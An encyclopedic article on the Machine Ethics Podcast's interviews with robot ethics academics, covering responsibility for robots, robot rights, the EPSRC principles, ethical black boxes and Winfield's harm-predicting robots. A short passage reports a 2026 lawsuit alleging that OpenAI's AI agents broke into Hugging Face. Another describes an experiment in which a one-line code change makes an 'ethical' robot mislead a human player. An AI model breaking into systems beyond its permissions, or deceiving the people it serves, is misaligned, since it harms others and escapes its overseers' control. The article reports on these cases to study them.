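# The Machine Ethics Podcast's interviews with robot ethics and machine ethics academics

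## The podcast, its academic guests and the surviving record

The Machine Ethics Podcast is a British series of interviews about the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). Ben Byford, a designer, developer and AI ethics consultant in Bristol, presents it and makes it with his consultancy, Ethical by Design. In episode 1, dated 8 March 2016, he talked to Nick Reed of TRL, a transport research organisation, about how Britain was testing automated cars. Episode 119, with Carol Roderick on the jargon of AI, came out on 1 December 2026. His guests in between have included lawyers, novelists, company founders and many academics who study how people should design and use robots, or whether anyone could build a machine that takes right and wrong into account.

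Byford worked mainly as a freelance web designer between 2009 and 2018, often as the go-between for developers and their clients, according to SOUR's *"Machine Learning Ethics" ft. Ben Byford* (2025), the page for a podcast on which he was the guest. He also makes computer games and teaches. In *Welcome to the Machine Ethics podcast* (2021), Byford traced the show to his interest in 2015 in AI, big data and the effects of automation, and to a wish to learn from people who knew more than he did.

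Byford told the philosopher Jen Semler that the show was "named before I realised that Machine Ethics was a thing" (Byford and Semler, 2026, *Moral Agents with Jen Semler*). According to *An ethos for the future with Wendell Wallach* (Byford and Wallach, 2024), he thought the phrase sounded cool, looked it up, found a research field of that name and got drawn into it. The field was then about ten years old. Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, and Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, had co-chaired a symposium on machine ethics in autumn 2005 and published a book with that title in 2011, according to their biography in the Machine Ethics Podcast's *Playlist* of machine ethics episodes. Wallach, who co-wrote *Moral Machines*, told Byford that perhaps a hundred people in the world cared about these issues at the start.

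The Machine Ethics Podcast's title is therefore a poor guide to its contents. Byford files only nine episodes under "Machine Ethics", and his interview with the computer scientist Joanna Bryson is not among them. The "about" page fairly describes a show that still centres on AI and its ethics but often turns to current affairs, the future of work and the environment.

### How the interviews run

Byford opens almost every interview by asking what AI is. In *Robot Rights with David Gunkel* (Byford and Gunkel, 2020), he asked about robots as well, and Gunkel, a philosopher, answered that AI is less a technology than an ideology, a set of assumptions about what thinking is and whether people can manufacture it. *Social robots with Bertram Malle* (Byford and Malle, 2019) began with the same question. Malle, a psychologist, declined to give AI a single definition but defined robots as machines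 with a body that process information intelligently and can move around in the physical world or at least change things in it. In *Safe and Moral AI with Rebecca Raper* (Byford and Raper, 2026), Raper, a roboticist, defined AI as the science of trying to replicate intelligence and said people should stop equating it with machine learning. She and Byford then discussed whether an intelligent machine need be a safe one. Guests' later claims about "AI" are hard to compare without knowing what each meant by the term.

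Byford closes by asking guests what excites them and what scares them about the future with AI. Semler, for instance, hoped for narrow, specialised tools and feared a slow erosion of human autonomy. Because the two questions recur, Byford has been able to edit the answers into several compilations, released since 2019.

The middle of the interviews is loosely structured. Byford thinks aloud and tries out his own formulations, and guests often reply "yes, exactly". In the Semler episode, Byford suggested that a machine might do the right thing without having "skin in the game", and Semler agreed that this was a good way to put it. Anyone citing these conversations has to distinguish the views guests volunteered from those they only agreed with, since agreeing with a friendly host is weaker evidence of a considered view.

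### Robot ethics, machine ethics and some related terms

*Robot ethics* is the study of how people should design, use and regulate robots. One of Malle's examples of a social robot was a hospital nursing assistant that moves from room to room, checks on patients and takes notes. A robot ethicist would ask who tested the machine before it went on the ward, what it is allowed to record about a patient, and who is responsible if it misses an emergency.

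*Machine ethics* is the attempt to build machines that take moral considerations into account in their own decisions. Raper described a household robot trained to put red boxes in the bin, which throws away a treasured toy because it looks like a red box. She used the case to show how a bias in software becomes a physical hazard when the software controls a robotic arm. In this case, the aim of machine ethics would be a robot that could recognise that the toy might matter to somebody, and leave it alone or ask first.

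The two overlap, and the guests do not strictly separate them. Semler said machine ethics seemingly aims to produce machines that do the right thing because it is right. Raper, who works in the same field, said in 2026 that she had come to care less about replicating human morality and more about assurance that a machine's decisions are safe. The broad definition above covers both aims.

A *moral agent* can act for moral reasons and be held responsible for what it does, as an ordinary adult can. Some machine ethics researchers aim to build an *artificial moral agent*, a machine that meets this definition. A *moral patient* is something whose treatment matters morally for its own sake. A baby is a moral patient long before it is a moral agent, and most people would say a dog is a moral patient but never becomes a moral agent.

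*Anthropomorphism* means attributing human traits, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human, as when someone feels sorry for a robot vacuum cleaner stuck under the sofa. *Transparency* is the degree to which people can find out what a system is doing and why. *Accountability* means that an identifiable person or organisation must answer for what a system does.

### The academic interviews

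The table lists ten interviews with academics who work on these subjects. The dates, topics and transcript availability come from the Machine Ethics Podcast's episode list and episode pages. The guests' fields come mostly from biographies on the site, which describe them as they were when Byford interviewed them.

| Guest | Field | Date (episode) | Subject | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joanna Bryson | Artificial and natural intelligence, University of Bath | 3 March 2017 (9) | Principles of robotics; "AI as slaves" | No |
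| Rob Wortham | Autonomous robotics (doctoral student), University of Bath | 21 April 2017 (11) | Robot transparency | No |
| Alan Winfield | Robot ethics and engineering, University of the West of England | 13 July 2017 (13) | Standards and transparency for robots | No |
| Susan and Michael Anderson | Philosophy; computer science | 11 October 2017 (15) | Machine ethics; duties for robots | No |
| Kate Devlin | Human–computer interaction, King's College London | 2 July 2019 (32) | Sex robots and intimacy | No |
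| Bertram Malle | Psychology and cognitive science, Brown University | 26 November 2019 (37) | Social robots, norms and trust | Yes |
| David Gunkel | Philosophy and media studies, Northern Illinois University | 20 October 2020 (47) | Robot rights | Yes |
| Wendell Wallach | Ethics of emerging technologies, Carnegie Council | 3 July 2024 (90) | Moral machines; a new ethos | Yes |
| Jen Semler | Philosophy, Cornell Tech | 4 February 2026 (108) | Moral agency in machines | Yes |
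| Rebecca Raper | Robotics, Cranfield University | 8 June 2026 (112) | Safe and moral AI | Yes |

Four of the ten date from 2017, when Byford released only eight episodes. Part of the reason is probably that Byford lives in Bristol, where Winfield works, and Bath is nearby. Wortham was taking his doctorate in computer science at Bath while Bryson taught the subject there, according to their biographies in the Machine Ethics Podcast's *Playlist* of robot episodes and elsewhere. The summaries of the Bryson and Wortham episodes both mention principles of robotics, and Winfield's page links to a set of them from a British research council. Agreement among these three guests is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

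### What the missing transcripts leave

Byford began to publish transcripts regularly in September 2019. The episode list marks only one earlier transcript, for an introduction to machine learning in March 2018. It marks none for the 2017 interviews or for Devlin's, which came less than three months before regular transcripts began. Coverage since then has been good but incomplete. Raper's first appearance, in August 2020, has no transcript, but her second does.

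Interviews with some of the best-known guests have no text that anyone can search, quote and check. Winfield's page shows 4,536 plays and downloads through the website and Bryson's 2,491, against 741 for Gunkel and 178 for Raper's second interview, though the older episodes have had longer to collect them. The audio of all these conversations is still on the site, so a patient listener could settle most of the questions below.

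The written record of Bryson's 67-minute interview is one sentence. In *AI as slaves with Joanna J Bryson*, Byford and Bryson (2017) discussed her work at Bath, the new principles of robotics, definitions of AI, an "ethical paradox of living forever" and AI as slaves, while trying not to mention Donald Trump. This shows that the slavery comparison came up, but not whether she defended, qualified or regretted it, and Byford may well have chosen the wording of the episode title.

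The summary of *Robotics and autonomy with Alan Winfield* (Byford and Winfield, 2017), a 43-minute episode, is slightly more informative. It lists how people should innovate ethically, the role of standards in designing and building robots, "how autonomous systems should be transparent", and how the study of robotics sheds light on human behaviour and intelligence. Winfield presumably favoured transparency, but the summary does not show how much of it he wanted, who he thought should be able to see inside the machine, or whether he discussed robots that make ethical choices.

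In the summary of *Sex Robots with Kate Devlin* (Byford and Devlin, 2019), only the phrase that sex tech can be "a positive enabling industry" leans towards a position. The episode also covered chatbots, taboos, deepfakes and the complexity of human intimacy. The summary includes no claim by Devlin about whether people are wrong to grow attached to machines, the point on which a comparison with Malle or Gunkel would be most interesting.

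Bryson also appears in a second recording, *What is AI? Vol. 2*, a compilation Byford released in June 2021. It includes her answer to his opening question along with those of Gunkel, Malle and nine others. *The Machine Ethics Podcast* (2021), a post on the AI research news site AIhub, embeds the audio of this compilation and of an earlier one that includes Wortham. The post names the speakers but has no text of their answers, and the podcast's own list shows no transcript for Vol. 2, so Bryson's definition of AI is available in both places only as audio. Neither compilation includes Winfield or Devlin.

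Byford's feed for podcast apps has audio files and summaries for the episodes of 2025 and early 2026 but no transcript files, so older episodes are unlikely to have them either. Automatic captions, where a platform such as YouTube supplies them, would need checking against the audio before anyone relied on them.

The 2021 welcome episode, which does have a transcript, opens with three short clips from past interviews. In one of them, a speaker gives the fifth item on a list, that people must be able to find out who a robot belongs to. Byford attached no names to the clips, so this one shows only that a guest once said it. The line sounds very like a principle of robotics, and Bryson, Winfield and Wortham are all plausible speakers.

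Even the published transcripts vary in quality. Software produced the Wallach transcript, which runs the two voices together without labels, so readers have to work out from context who is speaking. The Semler transcript has names and time stamps, but it prints "moral patience" where she means moral patients. It also preserves a slip in which she says consciousness is necessary for moral agency and immediately corrects herself, so quoting only the first half would attribute to her the opposite of her view.

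Bryson, Winfield and Devlin have also given interviews to other people that are easy to confuse with Byford's. John Danaher, a legal philosopher, interviewed Bryson for his own podcast in June 2017, three months after Byford did and on the same theme. On his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2017), he introduces her as best known for a 2010 article called "Robots Should be Slaves". Bryson, by then a professor at the Hertie School, spoke at length again in September 2023 in the Carnegie Council's *Is AI Just an Artifact?* (2023), which has a transcript. Winfield discussed new standards for ethics and transparency in robotics in Robohub's *Ethical robot behaviour with Alan Winfield* (2026). Devlin talked about the design of sex robots and their place in relationships on a podcast from New Humanist magazine, which also has a transcript.

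These interviews, like the guests' papers and books, are good evidence of what each guest thought at the time, but they aren't evidence of what any of them told Byford. Bryson's conversation with the Carnegie Council was more than six years after her podcast episode, and people who work on AI have had reason to change their minds since 2017.

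## Joanna Bryson on robots as tools and who is responsible for them

Bryson had already published on the principles of robotics, definitions of AI and "AI as slaves" when she discussed these topics with Byford in March 2017.

Philosophical Disquisitions lists, in order, the topics of Bryson's conversation with Danaher three months later. They discussed whether robots could be moral subjects (Bryson's term for moral agents and moral patients together), whether it is bad to grow attached to one, who is responsible for what robots do, and whether anyone could stop people from building person-like machines. Danaher's notes contain only timed headings, with none of her answers. They show that the two discussed the ideas in her 2010 chapter, but the argument itself has to come from that chapter.

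### Why owners and makers answer for robots

*Robots Should Be Slaves* (Bryson, 2010) defines a robot as any artificial thing in the real world that turns perception into action. This includes a digital assistant that listens and talks, and Bryson already had in mind software that buys goods online. The chapter grew out of a 2007 meeting on artificial companions, where some of the other contributors wanted machines to be friends or peers. Bryson wanted sellers, owners and the law to treat machines as servants, and she explained that by "slaves" she meant "servants you own".

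Bryson's argument starts from ownership. People design, build, buy and run robots. They set a robot's goals directly, or by specifying its intelligence, or more remotely by specifying how it will learn. However indirect their control, a human decision is always involved, since no robot would exist otherwise. Bryson concluded that responsibility for a robot should work as it does for any other tool. If the tool does damage, the operator is ordinarily at fault. If poor manufacturing caused the malfunction, the manufacturer may be at fault, and the operator can sue.

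An employer sets the goals of its staff, yet people may blame both when something goes wrong, so Bryson needs the further claim that a robot cannot take any share of the blame. In 2010 she supported it mostly by analogy. Nobody expects moral agency from a cash machine or a dishwasher, and she saw no technological reason to expect it from a gun that moves by itself. Shooting is more dangerous than cleaning, she wrote, but that doesn't make guns more moral than sponges. The analogy is a good reply to people who are impressed by a weapon's sensors, but a weaker one to someone who thinks a future machine might differ from a sponge in ways that matter for moral agency.

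Bryson objected mainly to how people talked about robots. American and European governments were funding research on autonomous systems, and some roboticists with government funding had suggested that robots might make more ethical decisions in battle than soldiers do. One of the works she cited for this was *Moral Machines*, which Wallach co-wrote. She compared blaming a robot to blaming a few "bad apples" among the privates for the abuse of detainees at Abu Ghraib, an American-run prison in Iraq. She thought the ultimate responsibility lay with the chain of command that had created the conditions there, and that an organisation's responsibility was even clearer when it had built the robot it blamed.

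Her best example has no advanced AI in it. At an unstaffed railway station the ticket machines may work well, and in more languages than a clerk could manage. Then a train fails to make its scheduled stop at six on a Sunday morning, and there is nobody to apologise or to order a taxi to the airport. The company has cut its wage bill and also lowered what passengers can expect of it, from what a reasonable person could do to what a machine can do. (Bryson's acknowledgements thank East Midlands Trains and Long Eaton station.)

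Bryson made two other objections in the chapter to treating robots as persons, both with weaker support. The first is that people will spend time and money on machines that they would otherwise have spent on each other. She pointed to the decline of social life in the twentieth century, but offered radio, television and computer games only as a likely explanation. She also conceded that isolated old people are healthier with a dog, so attachment to a robot might sometimes do good. The second objection is that calling a machine human devalues real humans. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had argued that it is safer to be generous, because trivialising a sentient being would be a serious mistake. Bryson fairly replied that generosity can also do harm, but she cited no evidence that it devalues humans.

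Bryson argued that robots will mind being used as tools only if somebody builds them to mind, and that builders have a duty not to. She said builders should back up a robot's memory off-site and mass-produce its body, so that nobody hesitates over whether to save a person or a robot from a burning building. In 2010 she thought a robot that could suffer was unlikely to be technically possible. In *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016), she allowed that building in suffering might be feasible, but said that doing so would be as unethical as putting faulty brakes on a car.

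So her view that robots are tools is largely a rule for manufacturers. Philosophers who object that a machine could be a moral patient do not refute it, because it does not depend on proving that impossible. But manufacturers do have to follow the rule. If one of them broke it, the robot's owner would own a person, which Bryson thinks is unquestionably wrong.

### The research council's five principles

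The "principles of robotics" on the episode page came from a British retreat in September 2010. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which funds robotics, ran the retreat with its counterpart for the arts and humanities. Fourteen people, including Bryson and Winfield, signed the principles. The EPSRC put them online in 2011, and a journal published them as *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016).

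According to Bryson, the organisers worried that the British public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food, and wanted to shift attention to how safe robots were. The participants added that robots are not responsible parties and that nobody should deceive users about what robots can do. She knew of no co-author who was entirely happy with the final text.

In plain language, the five rules are:

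1. Designers should not make robots as weapons, except for national security.
2. Designers and operators should keep robots within existing law, including privacy law. Humans are the responsible agents.
3. Manufacturers should make robots safe and secure, like other products.
4. Nobody should use the illusion of emotions or intentions to exploit vulnerable users.
5. Anyone should be able to find out who is responsible for a robot.

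The rules on weapons, law and safety correct Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, under which a robot must not harm people, must obey them and must protect itself. Boden and colleagues addressed their rules to the people who design, sell and use robots, rather than to the robots themselves as Asimov did.

Suppose a hospital's lifting robot drops a patient, who breaks a hip. If a joint failed because of a design fault, the manufacturer is responsible, as it would be for an ordinary hoist. If staff ignored the weight limit or switched off a sensor, the hospital is responsible. If the hospital had modified a robot that was already badly designed, Boden and colleagues expected the manufacturer and the hospital to share liability under existing law. The patient may not know any of this, so the group suggested a register like the one for cars, which would give her a name to start with. Bryson gave the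 example of a car that has smashed into your house. Even if the car is empty, you can trace its owner through the number plate, and she wanted the same to be true of robots.

The case gets harder if the robot has learned, over months on the ward, a grip that works on most patients but slips on this one. Nobody programmed the grip, and perhaps nobody could have predicted it. Boden and colleagues knew that robots might learn, and that users might make them do things their designers had not foreseen. They still held that one or more humans would always be legally and morally responsible, but gave little help in identifying them. Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, warned that replacing human agency with robots may affect how people assign responsibility, and that existing law may need to develop. Müller (2017), in *Legal vs. ethical obligations*, complained that the rules mix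 what the law already requires with what the group would like. Both appear in the hospital case, where a manufacturer's liability for a faulty product was already law but the register was only a proposal.

Bryson later gave a fuller answer in *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), arguing that machine learning is also design. Somebody chooses the algorithm and the training data, decides when the system is good enough to release, and decides whether to keep testing it as it continues to learn. Developers can document each of these decisions. Auditors look for records showing that a company's employees followed proper procedures; they don't ask how the employees' synapses work. A court could treat the lack of such records as negligence. In the hospital, investigators would ask who let the robot keep learning on the ward and who was checking on it. An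 event recorder like the one Winfield has proposed for robots would supply some of these records.

This largely refutes the idea that nobody can be held responsible for a machine that learns, but it doesn't guarantee that somebody was at fault. A manufacturer might document every step and follow good practice throughout, and its machine might still break the patient's hip. The manufacturer's records would then help to clear it, and the patient would need insurance, or a law that makes somebody pay regardless of fault. Boden and colleagues mentioned compulsory insurance only in passing.

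### Malle's objection to the word "slaves"

Malle brought up the word "slave" himself in November 2019, without naming Bryson. "I really do not like when some people call robots slaves," he said in Byford and Malle. He thought the term was wholly inappropriate given its history, and a harmful way to think about what robots are for. He preferred that robots have an assistive role, and perhaps a collaborative one.

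Some seventeen months before her episode with Byford came out, Bryson (2015) wrote in *Clones should not be slaves* that she no longer used the line that robots should be slaves in her talks, because nobody can say "slave" without invoking the history of human slavery. She had assumed everyone agrees that humans cannot be slaves, and had meant the word to underline that robots are not human. But she told Molinsky in *The Robot Uprising*, an episode of a podcast about science fiction, that many people took her to mean that robots could be human and that we should treat them badly. She regretted using the line as a title, which she had done because an earlier paper making the same case under a duller title had attracted no interest. In a note added in 2021, she said her metaphor might now seem "insane", and pointed out that engineers had long used "master" and "slave" for parts of machines.

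Changing the word doesn't fully answer Malle's objection, because he disliked "servant" as well. His group was developing a simple animal-shaped robot to help older adults with everyday tasks, and wanted it to need their help with some of those tasks. A machine that only serves, he said, partly makes its owner feel deficient. Here he disagrees with Bryson, who wanted owners to see a robot as an extension of themselves and to spend on it what its usefulness warrants. The disagreement is about design, and experiments with older users could inform it. Their views on responsibility are close, because the obligation Malle described, to "raise" robots well, falls on people.

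Gregory Hampton, who teaches literature at Howard University, raised a harder problem in the same episode as Bryson. When Molinsky objected that robots, unlike slaves, aren't human, Hampton replied that this makes no difference to the effect on the owner, because people who treat a thing like a slave will develop the same habits that slave owners once did. He offered no evidence beyond the historical parallel. If he is right, a politer name for the relationship Bryson recommends won't solve the problem, because the relationship itself causes it.

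### Gunkel's case for robot rights

In an October 2020 interview with Gunkel, Byford described Bryson as "diametrically opposed" to Gunkel's way of thinking and asked whether she was wrong. Gunkel declined to say she was. He said that opponents of robot rights cling to a "residual humanism", which puts humans at the centre and treats everything else as a resource, and he blamed the same way of thinking for the state of the planet. He did not say which step of Bryson's argument depends on this humanism.

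The charge has some force against the 2010 chapter, where Bryson assumed by default that human time and attention are precious and should not be wasted on things of no consequence. It has less force against her later work. In *Patiency is not a virtue*, Bryson (2018) openly assumed that ethics is the set of behaviours that maintains a society, though Gunkel could reject that starting point. Bryson argued that because societies make both their machines and their ethics, the place of AI is theirs to choose and can't be discovered by examining a robot.

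His own case begins with what a right is. He thinks the two sides talk past each other because both hear "robot rights" as human rights, such as the vote. He prefers the scheme of Wesley Hohfeld, an American jurist of the early twentieth century, who split rights into four kinds:

- A *claim* puts a duty on somebody else, as a lender's claim to repayment does.
- A *privilege* is the freedom to do something without breaching a duty.
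- A *power* is the ability to change legal relations, for instance by making a will.
- An *immunity* protects its holder from someone else's power.

A robot might have one of these and none of the others. Gunkel mentioned hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot that vandals destroyed in the United States. The law could give such a robot a claim against vandals without letting it own property or sign contracts.

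Gunkel then compared robots with rivers. Western law inherited Rome's division of the world into persons and property, so indigenous people in New Zealand who wanted to protect a river had to seek legal personhood for it. Damming a river matters because of the effects on the people, animals and places around it, since the river itself feels nothing. Gunkel thinks robots may need rights for the same sort of reason. He also expects robots' standing to change before their abilities do, as happened with dogs. His grandfather kept hunting dogs as tools and shot the ones that wouldn't hunt, whereas Gunkel's vet calls him a "pet parent", though dogs have changed little. He regards anthropomorphism as a normal part of social life.

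Hohfeld's scheme addresses part of Bryson's worry, because giving a robot a claim against vandals does not shift any blame onto it. The law protects a dog from cruelty and holds its keeper liable if it bites. A lifting robot could have similar protection while the manufacturer and the hospital stayed liable for the broken hip.

The river is a worse comparison, because a robot has a maker who would often like someone else to be responsible. Nobody built the river or gives it instructions, and no company benefits if the river is blamed for a flood. Legal personhood also tends to bring obligations as well as protection. Gunkel himself noted that Roman persons had duties as well as rights, and that the law treats corporations as persons to make them subject to it. If the lifting robot became a person in that sense, the patient might have to sue a robot with no money. Bryson argued against legal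 personhood for machines in 2017 with two law professors, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, and has likened such a machine to a shell company.

Byford suggested that the law might need more categories than person and property, and Gunkel agreed that it was under pressure to add them. An in-between category might protect a robot without changing who is liable. But neither of them asked who would pay when a robot with rights hurts somebody, so they didn't answer Bryson's main point. Gunkel came closest at the end, when he expressed a fear much like one Bryson has voiced since 2010, that the powerful people who make these machines would turn the debate to their own benefit.

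### When a company keeps control

Malle told Byford that if manufacturers let private owners choose how a self-driving car behaves in morally difficult situations, an owner who changes the settings is responsible for the result. He thought responsibility would be clearer with a shared fleet, because passengers would choose nothing and the taxi company, the city or the manufacturer would be responsible. Otherwise, it might be some combination of owner, user, manufacturer and policy-maker. With a shared fleet, people would know whom to hold responsible after a harmful mistake and how to fix the fault. He also expected private car ownership to be outdated relatively soon.

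He is probably right that fault is easier to trace when fewer people can change the settings, and a fleet would suit the register that Boden and colleagues had in mind. But a city that runs one company's cars on another company's software could still end up in dispute with both. The private owner's position is also less simple than Malle suggested, because the manufacturer decided to offer the setting that the owner picks.

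Bryson made a similar point in her 2023 interview with the Carnegie Council. She said that technology expresses what its users intend but also, increasingly, what the corporation allows them to do. She called AI "an extension of corporate intelligence". In 2010 she had pictured a household that owned its robot outright and set its goals. She still concludes that humans must take responsibility for the machine, but the people she has in mind now more often work for the company that supplies it.

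In the same interview, Bryson supplied the argument that the sponge example lacked. She said that people hold one another responsible through penalties, which work because humans, like other social animals, dread isolation and hate to lose face or money. A developer can make a robot say that it doesn't like being alone, but will not build in the aversion that makes prison a punishment, so it makes no sense to hold the AI itself responsible. This argument is better than the dishwasher analogy, though it also depends on what people choose to build. Fines work on corporations, which have no feelings either, because the people who own and run them lose money.

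In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI after its AI agents broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, penalties that would hurt a company but mean nothing to its agents.

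## Alan Winfield and others on building robots that act ethically

Byford and Winfield discussed standards and transparency, among other topics, in July 2017. Byford tagged the episode "IEEE". That engineering body had approved work on a transparency standard in December 2016, with Winfield as chair of the group. Byford also put the episode on his "Machine Ethics" playlist, so they may have discussed Winfield's ethical robot. Details of the robot come from papers and blog posts, most of which Winfield wrote before the interview.

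### A robot that predicts harm

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gave a small wheeled robot a simulation of itself and its surroundings, which they called a consequence engine. The engine runs through the robot's possible next actions, predicts where each would leave the robot and anyone nearby, and gives each result a danger score. In their illustration, 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into a hole. A person is walking towards the hole, and the robot has four options:

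| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Person falls in |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action that leaves the person least unsafe. Here it moves ahead and to the right and bumps into her, whereas a robot with only a rule against collisions would have let her fall. Winfield and colleagues noted that these rules resemble Asimov's first law, but they did not suggest that an ethicist would accept the robot as ethical in any formal sense.

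In the experiment, a second robot stood in for the person, and the hole was a virtual one, 60 centimetres square, in an arena about two metres across. The second robot could not detect the hole and drove straight at it, but it swerved around obstacles, so the ethical robot could divert it by getting in its way. Cameras tracked both robots. Twice a second, a laptop simulated the next ten seconds for each of about thirty possible actions. The scoring in these runs was more gradual than in the table, with one term drawing the ethical robot towards its destination and a stronger one drawing it towards any robot in danger.

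The robot avoided the hole every time when it was alone, and it protected a single stand-in every time. Winfield and colleagues then added a second stand-in, with both heading for the hole from the same distance. In 33 runs, the robot rescued one stand-in 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times.

Winfield (2014) wrote in a blog post, also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, that the robot clearly had time to save one stand-in. But it would start towards one, detect the other, and turn. He wrote that it "dithers" and "changes its mind", then admitted to a reader that this was "a bit too much anthropomorphic licence". He had deliberately given it no rule for choosing between the two, partly because he thought ethicists should write such a rule and partly because he wanted an evenly balanced dilemma.

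The 14 failures therefore reveal little about how hard moral dilemmas are for machines. The robot would probably have saved one stand-in in most of those runs if it had been programmed to stick with whichever it detected first. But the failures do show that engineers can't avoid the moral question by leaving it open. A robot with no rule for ties still does something, and in this case it often did the worst thing available.

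In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) examined what could be proved about such a machine. They rebuilt the scenario on a five-by-five grid and applied a model checker, a program that checks every possible run of another program. They could not prove that nobody ever falls in, since the hole sometimes lies between the robot and the person. But they proved that if the robot has registered both the danger to a person and a safe path to her, she does not fall. A safety inspector would value that guarantee, but it covers the robot's choice and not its sensors, so a real robot that failed to detect the person could pass the check and still let her fall.

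Susan and Michael Anderson, whom Byford interviewed in October 2017, started from several duties rather than one measure of harm. The summary of Byford, Anderson and Anderson (2017), *Machine Ethics with Susan and Michael Anderson*, lists "prima facie duties and robots" but does not name a robot. Prima facie duties are binding unless a stronger duty overrides them. The Andersons' best-known example, from a 2010 article in *Scientific American*, is an eldercare robot that reminds a patient to take her medicine. If she refuses, the robot can accept her refusal, remind her again later or notify a doctor. It weighs its duties to do her good, prevent harm and respect her autonomy, using a principle that the Andersons' software derived from cases on which ethicists agreed. The robot leaves her alone when little is at stake and calls the doctor when a missed dose could seriously hurt her. Winfield's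 rule does not consider her refusal, because it compares only how unsafe each action leaves her. The Andersons' design handles the refusal better, but it requires someone to specify how much harm a missed dose would do, and ethicists to agree on enough cases for the software to learn from. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of no real robots with even limited moral principles other than the Andersons' and Winfield's own.

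### The same robot, made to cheat

Dieter Vanderelst, a colleague of Winfield's in Bristol, worked with him on a humanoid version, and they found an awkward property of the design. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) describes a game with two buttons, one earning a reward and the other a penalty. One humanoid robot played a human who did not know which button was which. The other robot had that information and could do nothing, walk to either button, or point at either one.

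About once a second, the assistant predicted where each action would leave both players. It then scored each player's position by its distance *d* from the wrong button:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

The score is close to 0 for a player standing on the wrong button and rises towards 1 further away. The assistant took the action with the highest total, provided the best and worst options differed by more than 0.2. The robot's character depended on how the program computed that total:

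- *Ethical:* the total is the human's score. The robot points to the right button if she is heading for the wrong one, and otherwise leaves her alone.
- *Competitive:* the total is the robot's own score. It goes to the right button itself and ignores her.
- *Aggressive:* the total is the human's score with a minus sign. If she is heading for the right button, the robot points to the wrong one. If she is already going wrong, it does nothing.

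Only one line of code differed between the three. Vanderelst and Winfield concluded that engineering alone cannot prevent misuse. They considered making robots check their ethical rules against a secure server, which would disable any robot that failed the check, but thought this unlikely to stop a determined designer or hacker. They called for legislation instead, and cited the British principles of robotics for the view that robots are tools and that humans are responsible for them. Winfield and Bryson agree on this point, although he builds ethical robots and she would rather people stopped talking about machines as moral agents.

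The result is almost guaranteed by the design, since any program that picks the highest score will do the opposite if someone reverses the score. It does not show that research on ethical robots makes bad ones more likely, because someone who wanted a cheating robot could build the prediction software without first making an honest version. But the experiment does undermine any hope that a machine will avoid harm to people just because it can predict it. A buyer who hears that a robot has an "ethical layer" knows what the robot can calculate but still needs to find out who can edit the code.

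### Recording what a robot did

Winfield's main proposal for accountability is that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, so that investigators can find out how and why it caused an accident. He and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, argued for this in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017). The word "ethical" refers to the people who deploy robots, because Winfield and his colleagues think it irresponsible to deploy a social robot without a recorder. The box could also help explain a robot's own ethical choices, and *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) recommended that it log the internal state of any software that governs the robot's ethics.

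*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) gives a draft specification for a device that records time-stamped data on what a robot senses, what its motors do and what it decides, ideally with reasons. Data flows only from the robot to the box, so the box cannot affect the robot's behaviour. When the memory is full, new records replace the oldest. Each box must hold the name and contact details of a responsible person, much as the British principles require.

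The draft is stricter about the name than about the robot's reasons. In each operational record, only the time and a checksum are compulsory. The fields for sensors, motors, and a decision and its reason are all optional. That is understandable in a format meant to fit many kinds of robot, but a manufacturer could follow it and still leave investigators with no idea why the robot acted.

In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (2024), Winfield, Webb and colleagues tested a recorder in a warehouse accident that volunteers acted out that February. "Paul", who wore powered arm supports for lifting boxes, got into a scuffle with his supervisor "Mike", who fell and hurt his back. Paul then went on working alone, and a box fell on his face. Two volunteer investigators, who had not seen any of this, interviewed the witnesses and read the data.

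The recorder's data explained the second accident, because every reading dropped to zero when Paul fell, which showed that the device had lost power, as the organisers had planned. The investigators could not tell from the log whether Paul had pushed Mike. It showed no movement of the device's arms during the scuffle, but they had little confidence in that finding because an unplanned fault had stopped the recorder from capturing data from the muscle sensors. They recommended a fail-safe for power cuts, an alarm for failed sensors, and a rule that workers must stop when a manager tells them to.

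This is good evidence that a recorder helps when a machine breaks. But a power cut is easy to find in a log, and the investigators never had to explain a bad decision by software. The hospital robot that has learned an unsafe grip is a harder case because it would require that kind of explanation.

In 2026 the ethical black box still appears to be a research proposal with working prototypes, not a requirement for robots. The 2022 specification was version 0.1, and Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) set out the plan to develop it in the open. *AUDITA* (2026) describes a system for auditing groups of AI agents as the black box's successor, which also identifies the agent that caused the harm. According to *Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots* (2026), the EU's rules on machinery, AI and product liability now attach legal consequences to a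 lack of evidence about how a machine behaved. That gives manufacturers a reason to fit some kind of recorder, though not necessarily Winfield's.

The transparency standard has progressed further. IEEE 7001 defines measurable levels of transparency, and *IEEE P7001*, which describes the draft, lists the five groups they serve: users, bystanders and the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A nurse using a lifting robot needs to know what it will do next, whereas an accident investigator needs its log. A hospital could specify a level for each group when it orders the robot, and an assessor could check whether the robot meets those levels. The standard also covers software without a body, such as chatbots.

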